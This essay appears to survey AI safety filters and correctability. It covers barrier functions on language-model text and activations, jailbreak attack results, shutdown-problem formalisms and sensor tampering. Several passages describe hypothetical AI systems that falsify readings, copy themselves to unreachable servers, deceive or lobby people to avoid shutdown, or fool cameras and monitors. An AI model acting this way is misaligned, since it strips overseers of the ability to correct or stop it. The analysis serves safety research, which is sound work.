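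In a separate test, ReGuard gave advice only when its monitor rated the driver's intended action as unsafe. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with the ordinary driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with the other driver. ReGuard still intervened at 62 and 72 per cent of steps, respectively, and real drivers might stop listening to an adviser that intervenes so often.

The simulated driver is also a simpler opponent than the one in the theorem. Bajcsy and Fisac's filter has to withstand every action in the assumed range, whereas ReGuard learned to influence one fixed language model. If ReGuard had trained with only the ordinary driver, its training would not have required it to learn how to persuade the other driver.

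The training objective doesn't require the advice to be true. In one example, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacles and wrote the direction in capitals, which was reasonable because the danger was real. But a false alarm that moved the driver in the right direction would have earned the same reward. Bajcsy and Fisac had already warned that others could use their framework to build systems that manipulate people. To prevent this, designers would have to include deception in the failure set, but distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't measure deception.

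Pandya and colleagues list two main limitations of their method. It needs a simulator that gives reliable safety signals, which many uses of AI agents lack. The failure set is also fixed during training, so the filter can't yet adapt to people with different needs.

### Safe sets made of text and activations

Other researchers avoid needing a simulator by defining the safe set in the text itself or in the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes each word. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies a barrier condition to the text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) predicts from the activations whether the text will become offensive. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, which pushes the activations towards a learned safe set.

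| Method | What it certifies or estimates | Where the labels come from | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-LLM | a score of the text so far stays in the permitted range | the model that scores the text | control of the text and number of interventions |
| Latent reachability | the worst score still to come; no certificate | a classifier of offensive language trained on tweets | the same classifier's score of the finished text |
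| BarrierSteer | a score of the activations meets the barrier condition for one step | people or an automated classifier, judging whole responses | an automated classifier's judgement of new responses |

CBF-LLM combines Llama 3, which writes the text, with a smaller model, RoBERTa, which scores it. Suppose the current text has a score of 0.8 and the barrier condition lets the score fall by at most half with each token, which is a word or part of a word. The filter then blocks any token that would reduce the score to 0.3. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) point out in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that developers can use a different scoring model without retraining the language model. This is convenient, but the certificate then covers whatever the chosen model scores.

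Karnik and Bansal look further ahead by training a network to estimate the lowest score that will occur if the language model continues without intervention. If the estimate falls too low, their filter searches for a small change to the activations that raises it. The failure set contains text that the tweet classifier considers more likely than not to be offensive. This measure could count polite instructions for poisoning someone as safe and a novel that quotes an insult as a failure. They also assume that the language model always picks its most likely next token, but chatbots often choose at random among several likely tokens, so the same activations can lead to different texts.

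Each label in BarrierSteer's training data applies to a whole response, and the training procedure copies it to every token. If a response begins with "Sure, here is" and ends with instructions for making a weapon, the activations for "Sure" count as unsafe too. This may help the filter intervene early, but nobody has checked whether the harm was already unavoidable at that word.

When the activations leave the learned set, BarrierSteer calculates the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. Tran and colleagues prove that this correction preserves the set locally, using a model in which the filter directly controls how the activations change from one token to the next. This model does not predict the rest of the response. They state that the guarantee covers activations rather than the generated text and depends on the learned set capturing the intended meaning of safety.

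They tested four language models with nine standard attacks (prompts designed to elicit harmful responses) and an adaptive attack that searches for weaknesses in the defended model. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 → 0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 74 → 74 |
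| Ministral-8B | 51 → 1 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64 → 63 |
| Llama2-7B | 6 → 1 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24 → 1 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 25 → 13 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but its training data came from the same attack methods. Its success against the adaptive attack varied widely, and for Gemma it also varied greatly between runs. Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer keeps the models useful. This is true of three models, but Qwen's maths score fell by about half. Stronger steering blocked almost all adaptive attacks on Qwen, but it also made the model refuse 77 per cent of harmless prompts.

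Filters for different harms can be combined. Tran and colleagues trained a filter for each of 14 risk categories and merged them into a single function that never exceeds the lowest of the 14 scores, so keeping the function above zero keeps every score above zero. On average, a single filter reduced the share of harmful responses from 23 to 5 per cent, and the merged filter reduced it to about 1 per cent. Harms outside the 14 categories have no score of their own, though the filters generalise to some extent.

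### Why a valid barrier function is easy to find here

The distance to the obstacle failed as a barrier function for the car because its brakes had a limit. Language models seem to impose far fewer restrictions on the choice of barrier function. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of text generation, any function that meets mild conditions is a control barrier function, even if only the first token can be controlled. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a similar result for toxicity classifiers, which holds for almost every choice of the language model's weights.

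These theorems make certificates much easier to obtain, but they don't require the classifier to be right about toxicity. A classifier that detected mentions of food could also meet their conditions, and the filter would then provably keep the text free of whatever the classifier scored as food. The relocation claim is therefore especially strong here, because almost all the difficulty of ensuring safety has moved to the classifier.

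Another weakness is that a barrier function allows the text to come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, so a small modelling error could take it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter can keep the text a chosen distance from the threshold, and illustrates this in simulations with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Like the margin for the drone in the wind, this distance helps with errors smaller than itself. But if a classifier gives an excellent score to politely worded instructions for poisoning someone, the text can satisfy any reasonable margin and still be dangerous.

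### Which real-world harms can the sets represent?

Text classifiers are well suited to catching insults and bomb-making instructions because much of the evidence is in the words. But advice to add peanuts to a sauce is harmless for most people and dangerous for someone with an allergy. If two users type the same words and only one has the allergy, the filter can't tell them apart, as with the hot and cold pans, no matter how many examples it was trained on. The agent can find out by asking about allergies.

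Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources of information about people's needs: rules from designers, common sense learned by AI models, direct feedback, and inferences from a person's behaviour. The first two can cover hazards such as metal in a microwave, but the user usually has to tell the chatbot about an allergy. The chatbot might infer from someone's behaviour that a topic distresses them, but it can be wrong, and the user may never discover why it avoids the subject.

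Some harms develop over many conversations. A user might gradually stop seeing friends because a chatbot is always available, even if each response is kind and sensible. A filter that checks one response at a time can't represent this harm. A filter that predicts outcomes could in principle, but its designers would need a simulator that covers months of a person's life and a reliable way to measure isolation.

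Text classifiers have an advantage when the victim is someone other than the user. Bajcsy and Fisac define the true failure set by the user's critical needs, so it doesn't include a fraud the user commits against a neighbour. A classifier trained on harmful requests may recognise the fraud from the text alone. Designers could add the neighbour to an outcome-based failure set, but the AI would rarely receive information about what happened to him. It is even less clear what a classifier or simulator should measure to determine whether people can still correct the AI.

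## Can "people can still correct it" be written as a set of states?

If a chatbot's cooking advice burns people, its developers can retrain it once they hear about the burns. Engineers who choose the wrong lane limit for a car can recall the car and change the limit. People can fix both mistakes because they still control the system. Designers could therefore define the failure set as the states in which people can no longer correct the AI system, instead of listing every harm. As long as the system stays out of that set, people can fix their other mistakes.

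*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents keeping an AI correctable as a smaller target than encoding all of human morality. But this can't replace every other safeguard. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) warns that people may not survive the event that reveals a flaw in a system's goals.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, while a correctable state is a situation in which correction would work. A system that would resist shutdown may still be in a correctable state if it runs in a locked room without a network connection, and a cooperative system may not be in one if its off switch is broken.

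The safe set must also leave out states in which loss of control has become unavoidable. If an AI has just sent its own code to a server that nobody can reach, the off switch may still stop everything that is running now, but it can no longer prevent the loss of control.

### Three definitions and six hard cases

Suppose an AI system runs the pumps and the chlorine dosing at a city's waterworks. The overseer is the engineer on duty, who has an off switch that cuts the power to the system's computer. Each of these cases undermines her control in a different way:

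- Deception: the water is contaminated, but the AI's displays show normal readings.
- Persuasion: the displays are accurate, but over many months the AI has shown her carefully selected true examples that convinced her never to overrule it.
- Copy: the AI has started a copy of itself on a rented server, and the copy also controls the pumps.
- Delay: too much chlorine is already in the pipes and will reach homes within the hour, whatever she does.
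- Dependence: nobody knows how to run the pumps by hand any more, so the hospitals lose their water if she presses the switch.
- Authority: an intruder has locked her out of the control room, and the AI obeys him.

Under the weakest definition, a state is correctable if the computer stops when someone presses the off switch. Engineers can test this without any theory of what people know or want. But the switch works in all six cases, so all six are correctable under this definition.

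A stronger definition requires both that the overseer has the information she needs and that the whole system stops if she orders it to. If the definition required only that the AI would obey an overseer who was informed, the deceived engineer's situation would satisfy it, because the AI might well obey her if she found out about the contamination. "Informed" also can't mean that she knows everything, since no state would then qualify.

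The strongest of the three definitions also requires that the AI has not improperly influenced her judgement. In the table, a definition fails if it counts the case as correctable.

| Case | The off switch works | An informed overseer is obeyed | Her judgement is also free of improper influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Persuasion | fails | fails | succeeds if someone can define "improper" |
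| Copy | fails | succeeds if "the whole system" includes copies | succeeds on the same condition |
| Delay | fails | fails | fails |
| Dependence | fails | fails | fails |
| Authority | fails | succeeds if it specifies who the overseer is | succeeds on the same condition |

All three definitions fail in cases of delay and dependence because they cover only whether the order to stop works. They also need a condition on what happens after the system stops.

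The intruder example shows that obedience alone is not enough. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. According to the survey, designing agents that obey legitimate authority but resist misuse is an unsolved problem. Naming the engineer in the definition doesn't settle what should happen when she disagrees with the company or the company disagrees with the city. Holtman leaves policymakers to decide who may press the button. He notes that a system's owners may profit from behaviour that society wants to stop, and that emergency services may need to be able to press the button without asking the owners.

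### The original criteria and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four criteria for a corrigible system. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they are broken. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

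To study a small part of this mathematically, they asked what utility function would make an agent behave well around a shutdown button. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. They require five things of it:

1. It makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
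3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and people will press the button with a probability of 50 per cent. The agent expects 5. If deceiving people lowers the value of normal operation to 9 but cuts the probability of a press to 10 per cent, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from deception, so it deceives them. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent gains by giving up 1 to make a press more likely, perhaps by behaving so badly that people want to stop it. Neither incentive arises if shutdown is worth exactly as much as normal operation, but the value of normal operation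 changes all the time.

A method called utility indifference adjusts the balance automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensation of

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

where U_N is the utility of its normal goal, U_S is the utility of shutting down, and E stands for the expected value after the agent's first action. The agent then expects the same total with or without a press, so it won't pay anything to change the probability.

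Soares and colleagues show that this has two bad effects. In one example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. But it can also build a small arm that presses the agent's button if the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. The second effect is that the agent can fail the fourth requirement. An agent that writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery won't give up even the smallest amount of value to make the machines obey the button, because the compensation cancels any penalty it would suffer for leaving them unstoppable.

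Later proposals address some of these faults but have their own. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes Thornley's, in which the agent compares only histories of equal length and so doesn't give anything up to postpone shutdown. The paper objects that such an agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirements. It drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one, and it defines the problem relative to specified circumstances. That flexibility would help the waterworks, but somebody would have to specify the circumstances.

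Soares and colleagues assume that the agent always observes correctly whether anyone has pressed the button, and that the programmers already have U_S, which defines good shutdown behaviour. They call the second assumption unrealistic. An agent putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machines at once, but it would have to stay active for hours or days to take everything down safely.

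They also doubt that constraints are the right approach. They argue that if a toaster's design burns bread, the solution is not to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. On this view, a safety filter around an AI that would otherwise resist shutdown is the same kind of fix. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) likewise describes constraints that no agent could circumvent, however capable, as undemonstrated at the relevant level. The alternative is an agent that truly values accepting constraints, but according to the paper, that is the alignment problem restated. These are good reasons not to rely on a filter alone, but a filter can still help if the attempt to change the AI's incentives fails.

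### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the overseer in the definition. In their model, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the AI and all its subagents have shut down, and U is the human's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. U with the subscript S=0 is the utility if the system shuts down. An AI is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

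- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, for whatever reason, the system certainly shuts down.
- Vigilance: whenever E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I], the human requests shutdown. Here I is the information the human has.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting down does no harm on average.

These conditions guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0, so people are on average no worse off than at the neutral level. This holds because a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it has the higher expected utility, and the system obeys. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good. E[U] is therefore at least the expected utility of always shutting down, which is at least zero by the caution condition.

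Obedience covers copies of the AI, because S = 0 only if all subagents have stopped. Carey and Everitt added caution because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Caution is also relevant to the chlorine already in the pipes, since that harm occurs even after a shutdown.

However, vigilance and caution are averages, while a safe set has to classify each state. Suppose the waterworks displays always look normal. On 99 days in 100 they are right, and the service is worth 1. On the hundredth day the water is contaminated, the AI falsifies the readings, and the result is worth −50. If shutdown is worth 0 every day, continuing is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 on average, given what the engineer sees. She therefore counts as vigilant even if she never presses the switch. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI which ensures vigilance can't use deception to avoid shutdown,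 but their definition permits deception that is rare enough. They acknowledge that it permits other manipulation if the benefits are large enough. For example, the AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

Caution can be turned into a condition on states by requiring that shutdown does no harm from each state, rather than on average. We could then define

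h(x) = expected utility if the overseer stops the system in state x

and require h to stay at or above zero. This has the same form as the braking car's certificate, with shutdown as the evasive manoeuvre. For the car, an engineer can measure h in metres. For the waterworks, someone has to say how an hour without water compares with an hour of contaminated water.

Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution "value-laden" because both definitions contain the human's true utility function, U. They propose an algorithm that maximises a goal subject to vigilance, caution and obedience, but note that anyone who had U could build an AI that maximises it instead. Obedience doesn't depend on values, but the system still needs a concept of shutdown, because cutting the power could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network and ineffective if it has outsourced its work.

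An AI that shuts down whenever that would be best for the human has what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, but they show that this doesn't give the human control. One of their example chatbots manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down when it should because it has worked out the user's real wishes, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would still disobey. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to never obstructing changes in people's values, as long as those changes don't make people less vigilant.

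### Holtman's safety layer and hostile universes

Holtman adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises reward. He tests it on a simulated car factory, where the agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car instead. They will press it after six time steps unless the agent interferes. In any step, the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

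Without the layer, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When each lobbying action could delay the press by at least 1.5 steps, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25 steps. The layer adds a correction to the agent's reward when people press the button, equal to the future reward the agent would have expected under the old rules minus what it expects under the new ones. With this correction, the agent never lobbied, and people pressed the button after six steps at every level of lobbying power shown.

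This resembles utility indifference, but Holtman places the reward function inside the modelled world. Other things can change it there, so the agent has an incentive to protect it, including the part that governs shutdown. He also adds a sixth requirement to the original five, that the agent must maintain the sensors and machinery it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. Before the stop button is pressed, a second correction penalises the agent if it lets its ability to shut down decay.

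Holtman's proof covers two of the six requirements exactly, namely that the agent behaves as intended before and after the press. It depends on three conditions:

1. In every state, the agent's best action leaves its reward function unchanged.
2. The reward for an event doesn't depend on which reward function the agent has.
3. The rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

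A more complex version of the layer removes the third condition. Holtman thinks some version of the first condition is unavoidable. This condition fails in what he calls hostile universes. One of these contains an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, so no design can work there. In another, a cat offers the agent petrol cars if it removes its own safety correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing the reward function, the agent holds out for about 5,000 cars. But the penalty also makes the agent easier to blackmail, because it will make concessions to avert even an implausible threat to its reward function.

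The remaining requirements depend partly on engineering and partly on expectations about advanced agents. An indifferent agent will disable the button if that raises production by 1 per cent and leave it alone if that lowers production by 1 per cent, so designers have to make tampering reduce production. Holtman suggests that the agent might need a steady stream of cryptographically signed permissions from a remote centre, so that people can stop it by no longer sending them. Subagents are harder to stop because the shutdown rules in the factory count only finished cars, so a subagent that makes petrol engines could carry on after someone presses the button. Holtman expects, but has not proved, that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can stop, because their own plans may change.

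The layer also depends on accurate sensors. The reward function receives the number of new petrol cars and the button's position as facts, and Holtman explicitly excludes the possibility that something that only looks like a car could be counted as one.

### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi's assistant plays a game in which it can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It has five separate utilities:

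1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: zero, minus any change in the estimated probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every statement it makes is true, otherwise −1.
4. Caution: zero, minus a measure of how much its action changes what it could still achieve for a range of other goals.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

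The assistant maximises their weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that a gain in usefulness can't outweigh a violation of the safety requirements. Nayebi expresses this through three margins, all of which must be positive:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the penalty for an irreversible step. Nayebi's Theorem 1 states that in a single round, every optimal assistant then waits for approval, leaves access to the switch unchanged, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Within these limits, it is as useful as possible.

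Theorem 2 allows for errors. A failure means that the assistant doesn't wait, lies or takes an irreversible step. If the learned utilities are wrong by at most ε_model and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, then

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

For example, with weights of 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, B = 1 and c = 0.5, the margins are 48, 28 and 3. If both errors are 0.05, the bound is about 10 per cent. This bound degrades gradually, as the drone's did in the wind, and engineers want that in a certificate. But ε_model is the largest error over every possible course of the game, while the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. A low average on test data doesn't rule out a large error in an important conversation.

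In Theorem 3, the game lasts T rounds and the assistant can create subagents, which inherit the five utilities. A reward one round later counts for only a fraction γ of an immediate one. The bound becomes

P(failure) ≤ ε_γ × Σ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

with ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ) and ε₀ = 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ). The sum runs over the three margins, each of which has to be larger than ε₀.

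This last requirement is very restrictive. Δ₃ is smaller than α₄, while the sum of the weights in ε₀ is more than four times α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ is less than 1/9. An assistant with such a low γ barely plans ahead; Holtman's simulated agents use a γ of 0.9. With γ below 1/9, the last factor in the bound exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to guarantee anything.

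Two other parts of the theorem are weaker than they sound. Nayebi models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1, and the designer decides how much each action moves it. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter exceeds λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 96 per cent. The condition for net human benefit requires the assistant's worst expected usefulness, g, to be at least B. But usefulness can never exceed B, so g must equal B, and the formula then allows no error. The single-round results don't have these problems.

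Nayebi describes the framework as free of any "ill-defined human utility oracle", which is true of the first four utilities. But the results on human benefit assume that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm, in Carey and Everitt's sense, so the value-laden conditions return as assumptions about people and their circumstances. The four safety utilities also require someone who can determine whether a statement is true and whether the switch works. Even if those judgments were perfect, the utilities would permit the persuasion case, because the AI showed the engineer only true examples. The switch utility penalises change in either direction, so it discourages the assistant from repairing a broken switch, although Soares and colleagues wanted the assistant to make such repairs.

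Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the assistant. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the fact that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem). For any program, we can imagine an agent that does nothing until the program stops and then does something catastrophic. A method that could recognise all dangerous agents could therefore also tell whether any program will stop.

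This doesn't rule out certificates, which concern one system. An engineer can prove that a particular program stops even though no method works for all programs. Nayebi also gives an exception for arbitrary agents. If the check covers only a limited number of steps, a randomised algorithm can carry it out in a reasonable time without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data. The check needs a full encoding of both the agent and the environment, and it has to establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero, which test runs alone can't do.

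### A false image can satisfy the definition

All four proposals rely on a signal to show whether the switch works or whether the machines have stopped. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how such signals can mislead. Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to images people would approve of. Some of those actions produce good images by tampering with the cameras.

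The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Suppose the safe set contains every camera image that shows the diamond in its place. A certificate could correctly prove that the image will stay in this set, even if a thief has left a fake diamond or put a photograph in front of the camera. The same problem arises if the safe set is defined by a camera image of the engineer's off switch, or by a lamp that lights up when the switch is connected.

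In the earlier experiment with hot and cold pans, the colour camera did not record the temperature. Here, the model may well represent the missing fact, because it has to predict the effect of moving the camera to predict the next image. But people lack a reliable way to get that fact out of the model. They could train it on labelled examples, but if they don't notice the tampering in an example, they will label it "safe". The training then rewards answers that match what people believe, even when those beliefs are wrong.

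Extra sensors help, especially if the AI can't reach them. A scale under the diamond would show if it had been replaced by a photograph, and the engineer could take a jar of water to an outside laboratory. Regular shutdown drills would test the switch more directly than a lamp would. But a planner that searches for plans that produce good readings from every sensor may find one that falsifies them all, and an AI that can recognise a drill may behave differently in a real emergency.

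### Is correctability simpler than human values?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argues in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that a strong form of corrigibility requires knowledge of human values. He imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. The valet can influence the will by choosing which albums to put on top. A representative selection seems fair. But if the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also values flattery, it is unclear whether the valet should select photos with both in mind. If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, the valet has to choose between what the man values now, what he valued then, and what he now mistakenly believes he valued then.

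The next part of the argument concerns more powerful systems. Designers can list bad methods of influence, such as lies, threats and emotional abuse, and an AI could probably learn to avoid them. But if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation, no such list will be complete. Designers would have to judge the outcome instead, by comparing what the person now believes and values with what they ought to believe and value. An AI that can make this comparison has already learned nearly all of what it needs to know about human values, so correctability adds little.

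In the comments, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied that the test should be what the AI is trying to do. He wouldn't want an AI that tries to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If he asked it what it was trying to achieve, it would have to admit that it was trying to change his values or lie, and further questions would require more elaborate lies. Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will. Another commenter described an entirely honest AI that overrates certain kinds of moral argument. Its user could question it at length, get sincere answers and still end up with a mistaken view. Christiano accepted that risk because people who deliberate on their own also make moral mistakes.

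Christiano's test would distinguish some manipulation from honest error, but it depends on knowing what an AI is trying to do, which cameras and logs don't record directly. Armstrong's argument is strongest for an AI with almost unlimited powers of persuasion. It matters less for a weaker system, because a ban on lies and threats covers more of what that system could do to its overseer.

Several parts of correctability can also be specified with little knowledge of human values. Whether a copy is running and whether the switch cuts the power are questions about machines, though they may be hard to answer. Even dependence can often be estimated roughly. The waterworks could hold a drill to find out how long the city can manage without the AI, and nearly everyone would agree that a hospital without water is a harm. Armstrong allows that an AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes,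 and he thinks moderate forms of corrigibility are useful. So correctability is simpler to specify than all of human values, but the part about influence on the overseer gets harder to specify as the AI becomes more persuasive.

The comments also raise the question of whether the AI should answer to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the present user, and accepted that the AI and everything else in the world can change what that user wants. This makes the safe set hard to define. Suppose two engineers both believe that they should never overrule the AI. One reached this view from ten years of independent inspections, the other from examples the AI selected. If their present beliefs are identical, no set defined by present beliefs can include one and exclude the other, so the state has to include their history. Holtman's model does this by defining every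 state of the world to contain a complete record of all earlier ones. At the waterworks, this would require a record of the engineer's conversations and a model of how each conversation changed her mind.

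## Modelling the agent, its overseers and the world together

A certificate for the waterworks needs a model of the AI as well as of the engineer's changing beliefs, because the AI learns, writes programs and talks to people, and is part of what the certificate describes.

As with the cars and drones, the predictions don't have to be exact. The range of next states they allow must include the real one but be narrow enough that the safe set isn't empty.

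### What the model has to contain

| Part of the model | Counterpart for an aircraft | Where a bound on error could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions | the autopilot's control law | allowing for every action the system is able to take |
| Changes in the policy through training and memory | fuel burn, wear, adaptive gains | freezing the weights and clearing the memory |
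| The overseers' responses | the pilot and ground control | drills that measure how fast and how reliably people react |
| Other people and AI systems | other aircraft and the weather | limits on who and what can reach the system |

Engineers write an autopilot's control law as a set of equations. Developers also know a neural network's policy exactly and can run it on any input they choose, but they can't test every input. Proofs that cover whole ranges of inputs exist for small networks such as those in ACAS Xu, and even for those the solver sometimes ran out of time. A safety filter avoids the need to analyse the policy, because its proof allows for any action the policy might choose. For an aircraft, that means any position of a few control surfaces. For an AI with a computer and a bank account, it includes writing any program and paying anyone to do anything, so "any action" is a much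 weaker starting point for a proof.

An aircraft becomes lighter as it burns fuel, at a rate that engineers can calculate. An AI system also changes, because training alters its weights, and notes that it saves in its memory can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Freezing the weights and clearing the memory prevents these changes, but also prevents the system from learning. Developers who want to continue training could limit how far each weight moves, but a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so this limit does not provide the bound on the change in behaviour that a certificate needs. They could instead treat every new version as a new system that needs its own certificate.

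Drills at the waterworks can show how long the engineer takes to reach the switch, but they are much less useful for predicting what she will conclude after a year of reports written by the AI. If the model allows for every possible response from her, including ignoring all alarms, the safe set may be empty, as it was in the example of the child who might put metal in the microwave.

A safety proof can rely on another aircraft's top speed and tightest possible turn. Attackers, contractors and other AI systems have no comparable limit on what they can learn or decide. Designers can instead limit their access with passwords and separate networks, but then the proof depends on those barriers working. In 2026, several test environments that AI developers had assumed to be isolated turned out not to be.

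Even if each part had its own bound, the bounds would be hard to combine because the parts influence one another. At the waterworks, the AI's reports affect what the engineer believes, her ratings affect how the developers retrain the AI, and the retrained AI writes the next reports. An error in the model of one part can therefore grow as it passes through the others, like the error from the drone's delayed commands.

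### Why optimisation makes model error worse

Errors in the engineers' model don't affect which gusts hit the drone. But an agent that plans with a model compares many plans and chooses the one with the best predicted outcome, which favours plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Suppose the AI at the waterworks compares plans that all have the same true safety margin. The model's predictions of the margin have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. If the AI chose a plan at random, the prediction would be right on average. If it chooses the plan with the largest predicted margin, the results are:

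| Plans compared | Average amount by which the chosen plan is overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 standard deviations |

The model is equally accurate in every row. If one standard deviation is 10 minutes of warning before contaminated water reaches homes, the best-looking of 1,000 plans gives about 32 minutes less warning than predicted.

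This example is pessimistic because real plans differ in quality, so a search also finds plans that are truly better. If the true margins vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans is overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations, but it is also about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average plan. An agent could correct for the overrating by discounting its predictions. A commenter on an essay by Paul Christiano, discussed below, suggests using an estimate several standard deviations below the middle of its range, and an even lower one when the agent has searched more options. The commenter also expects errors in such estimates to have fatter tails than a normal distribution. In that case, a few plans have errors much larger than any real difference between plans, and a longer search is more likely to find them.

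Some of the bounds discussed earlier still hold under this kind of selection. If the error never exceeds ε for any plan, no search can find a larger one. But a statistical bound, such as the one from 300 random brake tests, shows only that the error exceeds ε in at most 1 per cent of cases. Ten of 1,000 plans could have errors that large, and the optimiser will tend to choose one of them if the error makes the plan look safe. The bound is still correct for plans drawn at random, but it need not hold for the plan the optimiser chooses.

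### Policies that exploit learned models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this problem to robotics work in the 1990s, when controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploited differences between the simulation and real physics. In 2015, researchers studied "planner overfitting", in which a planner finds shortcuts that exist only in a learned model, and noted that shorter planning horizons reduce it. The term "model exploitation" became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019. *RENEW* (2026) defines the term as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and that earn high returns in the model but not in the real environment.

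In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), researchers trained a policy for a ten-hero team battle game entirely inside a learned model of the game, then tested it in the real one. As training went on, the policy won fewer real games. Its kills and deaths also fell, because it was learning to stop fighting. Nothing the researchers measured inside the model tracked this decline, so anyone relying on the model alone would have missed it.

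*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a milder case with robots and a video-prediction model. In several comparison runs, the policy partly collapsed into actions that earned a high reward in the model but were poor or nonsensical in reality. Such a policy can appear to improve while its real success rate falls. But the researchers found that false predictions did less damage than one might expect, and that robots can still improve substantially if the errors don't dominate the updates that matter on real paths.

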